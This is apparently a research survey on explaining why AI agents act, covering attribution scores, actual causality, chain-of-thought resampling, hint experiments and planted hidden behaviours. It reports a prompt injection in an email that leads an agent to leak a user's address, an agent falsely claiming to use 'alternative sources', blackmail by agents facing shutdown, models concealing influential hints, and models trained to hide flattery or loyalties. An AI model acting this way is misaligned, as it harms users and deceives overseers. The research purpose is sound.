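gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

A large positive gain means the action became much more probable when the component appeared. The formula gives no gain to the first component because nothing comes before it. In many agents, that component would be the standing instructions.

The second stage looks for the important sentences within the high-scoring components. Let H be the history up to and including the component, and s one of its sentences. Qian and colleagues calculate:

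- Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s). This is high if the action becomes less probable when the sentence is removed, so it measures necessity.
- Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H). This is near zero or above if the sentence alone makes the action about as probable as the whole history does, so it measures sufficiency.

A sentence's final score is Drop(s) + Hold(s).

The researchers tested the method on eight runs of agents built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same model to calculate the scores. They wrote seven of the cases and took the eighth from GAIA. Three cases depended mainly on the agent's memory and five on its tools. The agent behaved properly in four cases, and in the other four it did something undesirable without causing an explicit error.

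In one of these, a user asked a personal assistant agent to read an email about a project. The email contained a hidden instruction to send the user's address details to an outsider, and the agent obeyed. The tool result containing the email had the largest gain, and the hidden instruction had the highest sentence score.

In another case, the method's result contradicted the agent's own account. An AI research assistant failed to find a report online, claimed to have used "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual based on the report. The highest-scoring component was the user's request, which described the report's findings in detail, so the agent probably wrote the manual from that description.

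To set the reference answers, five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. They then checked whether at least one of these was among a method's one, three or five highest-scoring sentences:

| Method | In the top 1 | In the top 3 | In the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and Hold | 0.9375 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
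| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 1.0000 |
| ContextCite (fits a simple model to many random removals) | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

All of these scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the researchers scored 16 components. If so, Drop and Hold beat the other two methods by two components in the first column, which is too few to show that it is better.

A more basic weakness is that the reference answers record what five readers found plausible, which may not be what caused the model's action. The measure also does not test completeness, because finding one marked sentence earns full credit even if the action depended on three.

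### Redundant and jointly required reasons

Adding Drop and Hold together creates a problem of its own. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.9 with the full history, and consider four kinds of sentence:

| Kind of sentence | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only reason | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.89 | −0.06 | 2.83 |
| One of two redundant reasons | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
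| One of two jointly required reasons | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.89 | −2.89 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | −2.89 | −2.89 |

For the redundant sentence, Drop is log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0, because the other sentence keeps the action just as probable. Hold is log 0.85 − log 0.9 ≈ −0.06. For the jointly required sentence, Drop is log 0.9 − log 0.05 ≈ 2.89 and Hold is −2.89.

The sum correctly ranks the only reason highest and the irrelevant sentence lowest. But it gives almost the same score to redundant and jointly required sentences, which call for different responses. If an email contains two sentences that mislead an agent only in combination, deleting either one prevents the harm, but if it contains the same malicious instruction twice, deleting only one copy does not. Reporting Drop and Hold separately would distinguish these cases.

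This kind of redundancy is called overdetermination, and it makes any test that removes one item at a time fail. Each of the two malicious instructions has a Drop of 0, so both could look harmless. Removing both would reveal the effect, but the investigator has to know which sentences to remove together, and even twenty sentences form 190 pairs.

The gain in the first stage has a related fault, because it depends on the order in which the components arrived. Suppose the action has a probability of 0.05 before either of two components appears and 0.9 after both:

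| Relation between the components | Gain of the earlier one | Gain of the later one |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 2.89 | 0 |
| Jointly required | 0 | 2.89 |

In the lamp example, if the model will book a train only once it has both the depot's opening hours and the lamp's weight, the explanation attributes the booking entirely to whichever fact arrived second. If the manager had sent the facts in the opposite order, the explanation would have changed even though the agent's reasons had not.

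A step can also have a large gain when it only restates information. In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, a user told a delivery agent about a rainstorm. The agent updated its memory to show heavy rain and high risk, and moved a package from the front door to a garage. The memory step had the largest gain, although it only passed on what the user had said. Someone who wanted to know where the decision came from would need the user's message too.

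Averaging each component's gain over every possible order removes the effect of order. This average is the component's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Shah applies it to whole steps of an agent's run. In a simulated agent that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step about 0. The values added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

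This is a fair division of credit, but it does not reveal how the two causes were related. In the table above, each component's average is 1.45 whether the two are redundant or jointly required. A measure of interaction does separate them:

interaction = log p(both) − log p(first only) − log p(second only) + log p(neither)

For the redundant pair this is −2.89, and for the jointly required pair it is +2.89.

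Interactions between words can be easier to detect in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), than in probabilities. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. Some tests used planted rules that either of two words could trigger. In these cases, an analysis based on probabilities recovered the interaction 57% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, while the same analysis based on log-odds recovered it 89% to 100% of the time. When one word has already brought a probability close to 1, a second can hardly raise it, but the log-odds can still rise noticeably.

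### Actual causes

The usual starting point for deciding what caused a particular event is the but-for test, which lawyers also use. The flood caused the booking if the agent would not have booked a train but for the flood. This test also fails when the event is overdetermined. In *Causes and Explanations* (2001), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causality meant to handle such cases. Halpern gives a simpler version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

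The definition needs a causal model M, which consists of variables and an equation for each one that shows how it depends on the others. A context u fixes everything that comes from outside the model. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and φ the event to be explained. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

1. Both happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables W with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In other words, φ would not have happened if X had been different while the variables in W stayed as they actually were.
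3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The arrow means that someone sets a variable from outside, overriding its equation. The second condition is the but-for test, except that it may hold other facts fixed at their actual values. The original definition also allowed changes to those other facts, within limits.

Recall the version of the shop's BDI agent with both a rail rule and a collection rule, on a day when all four beliefs hold. Its behaviour follows the equation

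train = (open ∧ light) ∨ (flooded ∧ collecting)

No single belief is an actual cause under Halpern's version, because the agent would still book a train without it. Four pairs of beliefs are causes: open and flooded, open and collecting, light and flooded, and light and collecting. Halpern calls each member of such a pair part of a cause. The pairs match the necessary reasons that Darwiche and Ji's method finds for the booking. Under the original definition, each belief is a cause by itself. For example, if the road had been dry, the booking would have depended on the depot being open.

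Neither result identifies the beliefs that the agent used. For that, the model has to include the order of the rules:

- rail rule runs = open ∧ light
- collection rule runs = flooded ∧ collecting ∧ ¬(rail rule runs)
- train = rail rule runs ∨ collection rule runs

On this day the rail rule runs and the collection rule does not. If we freeze "collection rule runs" at its actual value, false, and suppose the depot was closed, the rail rule fails and nothing books a train, so the open depot is a cause. The light lamp is a cause for the same reason. Changing the belief about the flood makes no difference, whatever we freeze, so it is not a cause. If the programmer reverses the rules, the flood and the collection service become the causes instead.

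Halpern discusses an example with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, but Suzy's throw is the cause because her rock hit it.

The definition therefore gives the right answer for both versions of the agent, but only because the model includes their internal workings. The investigator has to know the equations or be able to block one rule and see whether the other books the train.

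Nobody has such equations for a language model. An investigator has to choose the variables, and the choice affects the result. Halpern shows that adding variables for the mechanism can turn part of a cause into a cause on its own, or into no cause at all. The definition also assumes that the context determines everything, so the context would have to include the random numbers used to generate the text. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

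*CausalFlow (2026)* applies a much simpler version of the idea to agents that fail a task. A language model proposes several corrections to one step, the system reruns everything after each correction, and the step counts as responsible if any rerun succeeds. If the agent's behavior varies randomly between runs, a step that had no effect can be counted as responsible. For example, if reruns succeed 20% of the time whatever the correction, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. Comparing the success rate with that of uncorrected reruns would avoid this.

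### Resampling the written reasoning

An agent's chain of thought provides some of the intermediate steps that a causal model needs. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so researchers can use resampling, in which they keep the reasoning up to a certain sentence, let the model write a different continuation, and see whether the answer changes.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to a model with 14 billion parameters solving mathematics problems. They chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original.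 The importance of a sentence S is then

importance(S) = D(P without S ‖ P with S)

where each P is the distribution of final answers and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110, without a leading zero, and each of the other four 6s takes four digits. The model first counted four digits for every 6, which gives 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its expected accuracy rose sharply.

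An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, missed this sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across all the solutions, the older test tended to pick out sentences that calculate, while resampling tended to pick out those that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step. An investigator who reads only the last few sentences before an agent's action could similarly miss an earlier sentence that led to it.

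Resampling an early step also changes everything after it. Shah points out that this can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter, because rerunning from that point also reruns a later, decisive step, which may then go differently. He proposes finding the latest step from which rerunning still clearly changes the outcome. This works when one step was decisive, but if two steps were jointly required, it identifies only the later one.

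*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that removing steps one at a time from a chain of thought changed the result for at most 8.9% of steps in any combination of model and problem set. The other steps may still have contributed, since several may have been redundant with one another, or the model may have repeated the missing idea later.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address such repetition in *Thought Branches*. In their scenario, an agent called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. If an idea reappeared later in a run, they resampled again from that point and counted how many attempts it took before the idea stopped reappearing. They then measured the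 idea's importance using only continuations in which it never returned.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003. If an agent initially chose one of two options 70% of the time, a divergence of 0.003 would mean a change of three or four percentage points. Sentences about planning the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mostly rationalizations, but they call this a null finding and do not claim to have ruled out self-preservation.

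That caution is appropriate, because the experiment removed only the model's statements about survival. The emails about the wipe stayed in the context, so a survival motive could still have influenced the plan without the model stating it. Testing for that motive would require removing the threat from the emails and measuring how often blackmail still occurs.

Another experiment in the same work shows that a stated reason can be a real cause and still leave out something important. A smaller model read résumés for an IT job and decided whether to interview each candidate. The résumés differed only in the name and email address, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. The researchers generated 500 decisions for each version, resampled the reasoning once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings.

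Calling a candidate overqualified, for example, made a rejection more likely. But the candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender affected which sentences the model wrote. In a comparison of Black women with white men, differences in the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on decisions, although this part of the analysis was statistical and used no resampling. The models virtually never write that ethnicity or gender influenced them. "Because the candidate was overqualified" could therefore be a sound but incomplete explanation of a rejection.

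The résumé experiment also shows why resampling is better than counting. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, so a log miner would give it a confidence of 0.99. But its causal effect was tiny, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

### Contexts the agent would never meet

All of these tests assume that the model treats an edited context as it would treat a real one, which is doubtful when the edited text is unlike what the model normally receives. Delaunay notes that deleting a word at least leaves ordinary text on either side, while replacing it with a placeholder inserts a symbol that may never have appeared in the model's training data. If the manager blanks out one line of the weather report, the agent might look up the weather again because the report seems damaged.

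Qian and colleagues' Hold score is an extreme case because it measures the probability of an action given only one sentence, without the request, instructions or list of tools. A model that receives only "The lamp weighs 12 kg" has no basis for calling a booking tool. The score may then depend mostly on whether the sentence and the action share words. A fairer test of sufficiency would keep the instructions, request and tools, and remove only the other evidence.

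Macar and colleagues measured how much unnatural edits matter. They tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts. These sentences were handwritten, or came from another model or a different run of the same model, and they had little effect on the final decision. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences and selected those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

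The models ignored 11% of the selected sentences in the blackmail scenario, compared with 25% to 28% of the others. So if an investigator inserts a handwritten sentence and finds no effect, the reason may be only that the model ignores text it would not have written. But this remedy can be used only for text that the model produces. The weather report comes from a tool, so the manager has to write any replacement.

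The measured effect also depends on what replaces the original text. Suppose the agent books trains in 70% of runs with the original flood report, 60% with no report, and 40% with a report that the coast road is clear. The flood report then has an effect of 10 or 30 percentage points, depending on the comparison. Both figures are correct, but the first compares knowing about the flood with having no information, while the second compares it with being told that the road is safe, which gives the agent a new reason to send a van. The manager should choose the comparison that fits the question and state which one was used.

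A control can reveal some side effects of an edit. Removing the weather report also shortens the context and moves the tool descriptions closer to the rest of the text. If removing an irrelevant passage of the same length lowers the rate of train bookings just as much, the flood was not responsible for the change. *Why did my model do that* describes several investigations of this kind. It recommends edits as the most effective way to check a suspected motive, but warns that it can be hard to tell what an edit has changed. Because the true motive is often unknown, the researchers look for agreement between methods that are unlikely to share the same errors.

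## Test cases in which the reason is known in advance

Researchers can test explanations against a known cause by supplying the cause themselves. They introduce something that might influence a choice, confirm that it changes what people or models choose, and check whether the explanations mention it. For example, the furniture shop's manager could list the rail tool first in half of the agent's runs and second in the other half. If the agent booked more trains when rail came first, the order would be a known cause of some of those bookings, and explanations that never mentioned it would be incomplete.

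### People who denied a measured influence

The best-known experiments of this kind are on people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

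In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight tests like this one, memorising a related pair raised the average rate of the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

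These results concern completeness, but Nisbett and Wilson also tested soundness by asking about things that turned out to have no effect. They had 152 students read a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

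Students who had not read the description predicted almost the same effect as the others reported. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, without observing the process behind it. On this theory, a report can be correct only when the true cause also happens to be plausible.

An experiment by the psychologist Maier (1931) tested both the soundness and the completeness of people's explanations. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. When Maier casually set one cord swinging, they typically thought, within 45 seconds, of using a weight to make a pendulum. After persistent questioning, just under a third credited the swinging cord. Maier had given some people a useless hint beforehand by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the swinging cord had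 not.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't measure how often people are wrong in general. They also accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

The main reply came from Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller in 1978. According to the summary on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute. The last objection is strong, because if even a correct report counts as a lucky guess from a general theory, no number of correct reports could show that people have access to their reasons. Smith and Miller thought it more useful to ask under what conditions people have such access.

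*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers differently, by arguing that introspection should reveal the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process. In Malle's terms, the position of the stockings belongs to the causal history. A shopper who said she chose the last pair because it seemed the best made may have given a true reason, with the position explaining only why it seemed so. Her explanation could even be complete, if it has to cover only the beliefs she acted on. Cue experiments use a wider standard, under which an explanation should mention anything that changed the choice.

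### Hints that change a model's answer

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that no experimental research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. Researchers have since applied Nisbett and Wilson's design to language models, which suit it better than people do because a researcher can ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, with no memory of the first attempt carried over.

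Turpin and colleagues applied this approach to chains of thought in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the example answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models that write long chains of thought before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training rewarded the use of hints, the models relied on them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

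Young repeated the test on 12 models whose networks are available to download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model changed its answer and the new answer was the one the hint suggested. Young then measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, in two ways:

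| Content of the hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged (single judge) | Acknowledged (keywords, then a panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
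| Someone broke into the answer key and found this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It is the hint most like the stockings study, but it changed only 186 answers.

The single judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method first searched for keywords, counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. Overall, the judge found acknowledgments in 69.7% of cases and the other method in 82.6%.

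The two methods' results differed most for the professor's opinion, probably because models often mentioned it without saying they were relying on it. A model might note the opinion in its chain of thought, argue for the same answer on other grounds, and then choose that answer. The cause appears in the chain of thought, but a reader would come away with the wrong reason for the choice.

The judge's figures for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three explanations: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. These percentages therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so a figure such as 25% or 75% is not a fixed rate of honesty.

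A model's final answer is much less informative than its chain of thought. A rough keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought and about 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A manager whose provider withholds the chain of thought would miss most of these acknowledgments.

### Actions that follow a cue by coincidence

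An action can follow a cue without being caused by it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as caused by a cue if it occurs with the cue and would not have occurred without it. The paper then defines causal recall, r, as the share of these cases in which a monitor (a person or program that reads the chain of thought) can detect the cue's influence.

Nobody can measure r directly, because no single run takes place both with and without the cue. But three rates are measurable:

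- p₁ is the rate of the action with the cue.
- p₀ is its rate without the cue.
- m is the share of the actions taken with the cue in which the monitor detects its influence.

If p₁ is greater than p₀, the cue must have caused at least this share of the actions taken with it:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Fu and colleagues prove that r then lies between two limits:

max(0, (m + R − 1) / R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, m / R)

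Suppose the shop's agent books 70 trains in 100 runs with the weather report and 30 in 100 runs without it. The report then caused at least 40 of the 70 bookings. Suppose the agent also credits the flood in its chain of thought for 42 of the 70. If those 42 include all 40 caused bookings, r is 100%. If they include all 30 bookings the agent would have made anyway, the agent credited the flood in only 12 of the 40 caused bookings, and r is 30%.

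More runs would make the three rates more precise but would not close the gap between the two limits. If the agent never took the action without the cue, R is 1 and both limits equal m. A researcher should therefore try to choose a cue that pushes the agent towards something it would not otherwise do.

Guan and colleagues proposed the upper limit as a score in 2025, but Nisbett and Wilson had used much the same ratio in 1977. They divided the number of people who said the word pairs had influenced them by an estimate of the number actually influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight target words. At 244%, far more people reported an influence than had probably experienced one, so their reports were unsound as well as unreliable about the cue.

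The limits also allow a rough check on Young's results. There were about 5,976 runs with each hint, and moving the wrong answer to the top produced 186 switches to it. Chance alone probably produces no more switches than that. If 186 of the 650 switches after the hint about an earlier conversation happened by chance, the judge's figure of 35.5% is compatible with a causal recall from 10% to 50%. For the stolen answer key, which changed far more answers, the range is only 78% to 84%. Some explanations that don't mention the weakest hint may therefore be correct, because the hint had not changed the answer.

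This method also leaves out any influence that did not change the action, so it largely misses overdetermined actions. A hint may have affected how a model reached an answer it would have given anyway, but neither Young nor Fu and colleagues count that influence.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

The shop's agent learned about the flood from a tool, while most cue experiments put the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 models for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Text revealing the user's leanings appeared either in the user's message or, with the same wording, as the result of a tool call.

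A language model read only the answer and judged whether it took the user's side. Separately, it read only the chain of thought and judged whether it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user. The researchers then calculated how often an answer took the user's side without such a statement. This happened more often with tool results for all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points. For most models, it also happened more often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when they read a summary of it.

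The setting is closer to an agent's work than a multiple-choice test is, but the evidence that the cue caused each answer is weaker. Each question had two sides, so a model that picked a side at random would have matched the user about half the time. The actual rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without the cue, but that doesn't establish what it would have said in a second run. If tool results influence models less, more of the matches in that condition could be coincidences, and omitting the cue from the chain of thought would be correct in those cases.

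The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves, so their results concern how a model uses information from a tool, not why it looked for that information.

Telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

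Gema and colleagues also tested how much the chain of thought helps a monitor detect that a model has adopted a preference. They used AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen case of adoption higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing would score 0.5. With the full transcript, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 0.71 to 0.73. The chain of thought contributed only 0.01 to 0.02 of this when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained slightly more from the chain of thought, 0.020 to 0.027, in all conditions.

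*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reverses the usual experiment by withholding evidence that an agent should need before it takes a consequential action. Agents sometimes went ahead anyway, and they reacted more to a requester's conflicting claim than to missing evidence. If the shop's agent books a train without checking the item's weight, it is doubtful that weight was the reason for its other bookings. But the paper measures whether the trace contains support for an action and makes no claim about what the model relied on internally.

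### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

In cue experiments, researchers choose situations where they expect to find omissions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead ask whether a model's explanations are useful on ordinary questions. They reason that a faithful explanation reveals how the model decides, so it should help an observer predict the model's other decisions.

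In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, whose record differs in one or two features. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If A is the accuracy of these predictions, the score is

gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

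For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, because it removes 30% of the errors.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain was between 11% and 37%. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer were less helpful, even when they came from a stronger model. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model can only guess at its reasons from general knowledge, since a stronger model should guess at least as well.

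However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

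These results are compatible with the cue experiments, because an explanation can include enough of the true reasons to improve predictions and still leave out a hint that changed the answer. Omitting a factor that stays the same in every test question does not affect the score. If the rail tool always comes first in the list, an explanation that omits the order of the tools will predict the agent's bookings as well as one that includes it.

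Prediction also cannot distinguish between agents that behave alike for different reasons, such as the two versions of the shop's BDI agent, which have their rules in opposite orders. An explanation that described the wrong version would still predict every booking correctly.

### Training models to report what drives them

A stricter test would use several known causes and make them impossible to guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this by training preferences into two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes. Each character gave attribute i a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100, and chose the option with the higher score:

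score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i. The training examples showed 50 choices by each character but never the weights. The researchers then used thousands of new choices to estimate the weights the models were applying, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute.

They next trained the models to report the weights of half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation:

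| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the training examples and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and reports by the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights the model used and its own reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights the model used and its own reports, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The result in the second row addresses Smith and Miller's objection to Nisbett and Wilson's claim. Because the weights were random, a model could not infer them from what usually makes a flat attractive, and the untrained models' reports were close to useless. The trained models' accuracy must therefore have had another source, although Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether it was introspection.

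Training the models to report their preferences also improved their accounts of preferences that the researchers had not trained into them, which suggests that they learned more than the answers to one kind of question. But even a correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained. The models were also reporting a general preference, which is easier to check than the reason for a single past action. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines the harder question of whether models can learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms.

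Fu and colleagues trained models to report cues in their chain of thought. They built pairs of tasks, one with a cue and one without, and encouraged models to describe how they had used or rejected the cue. All three training methods they tried generally improved scores based on both the upper and the lower limit of causal recall. In one test, however, the upper-limit score rose by 12.45 points while the lower-limit score fell by 6.22, so it is unclear whether that model had become better at reporting the cues that changed its answers.

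This training could make explanations less sound, because a model that has learned to mention cues may also cite cues that did not affect its answer. Fu and colleagues guard against this by lowering a model's score if the monitor detects an influence when the answer did not follow the cue. If the answer followed the cue by coincidence, however, a false claim that the cue influenced it would raise the score.

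### Models with a hidden behaviour

Some researchers train a tendency into a model and ask an investigator to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on fictional documents that describe it.

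To confirm that the training had worked, the researchers tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its trained behaviour. All the models displayed it more strongly than the original Llama model. At first, many readily admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. The models then admitted to it much less often but still displayed it. So a model's report of its own tendencies can be accurate at one stage of training and useless at a later one.

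The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and, in most tests, also had one extra tool. It then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that generates many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
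| A helper that writes the first words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first two kinds of helper build on techniques from a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues. Tools that examine or change a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that only prompt it. Some tools produced useful clues, but part of the difficulty was that the investigator did not use them enough or could not separate them from noise.

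The success rates also varied with how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents. It helped only modestly with models trained with conversations, and those gains largely disappeared after the stronger form of training against confession. A hidden tendency that arose by accident might not resemble the tendencies in either group.

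An investigator needs only one correct prediction out of ten to succeed, so the other nine could be false accusations. The benchmark therefore tests whether an investigator finds the known behaviour, not whether its findings are sound. The known behaviour is also only part of an explanation. If a model flatters a customer, its training explains why it has that tendency, but the training is what Malle calls causal history, and it doesn't show what the model took into account in that conversation.

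### People who mark where a run went wrong

When researchers cannot plant a cause, they often use the judgements of people who read the traces as the reference. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from multi-agent systems. For each failure, annotators marked the agent responsible and the step at which it made the error, and explained why the task had failed. *TRAIL* (2025) provides 148 traces in which people marked errors according to a fixed list of types.

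Language models at the time matched these annotations poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested on TRAIL, scored 11%. On Who&When, the best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

Even a perfect score would not explain the agent's reasons. In the run where the manager set a limit of £40 and the agent booked a train for £45, one annotator might mark the booking as the error, while another might mark the earlier step at which the agent guessed that rail would cost about £30. Both would be identifying where the run departed from what the manager wanted, not why the agent chose rail over a van. It may have done so because of the flood, the standing instructions or the order of the tools.

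Anyone who calls a step decisive also claims that the run would have succeeded if that step had been different. An annotator who only reads the trace has to guess whether it would have, and people can disagree even on simpler questions. In the airline tests described earlier, two separate human reviews disagreed about whether nine of the 50 tasks were faulty.

Annotating failures also does not explain most successful actions. *Annotrace* (2026), which describes software for annotating individual steps, gives the example of a group of agents that answered a question correctly after wasting eight search cycles. One agent had claimed to have verified something that its own reasoning contradicted. Marking every step would reveal these faults, which a label for the whole run would not show. But establishing the reason for a successful step would still require a different kind of evidence.

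### Comparing the sources of ground truth

Each kind of reference answers a different question, so an explanation can do well against one and badly against another. The table includes two kinds from earlier sections, an agent's program and the rerunning of a recorded action:

| Source | What it establishes | Test of soundness | Test of completeness | Why results may not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
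| The agent's program | Which beliefs its rules check | Yes | Yes | Language models have no such rules |
| A planted cue | That the cue made the action more likely | Only if the cue had no effect and the explanation cites it | For that cue only | Real causes may be less obvious than planted ones |
| Trained preferences | Roughly how much each listed attribute matters | For those attributes | For those attributes | The model reports a general preference, not the reason for one action |
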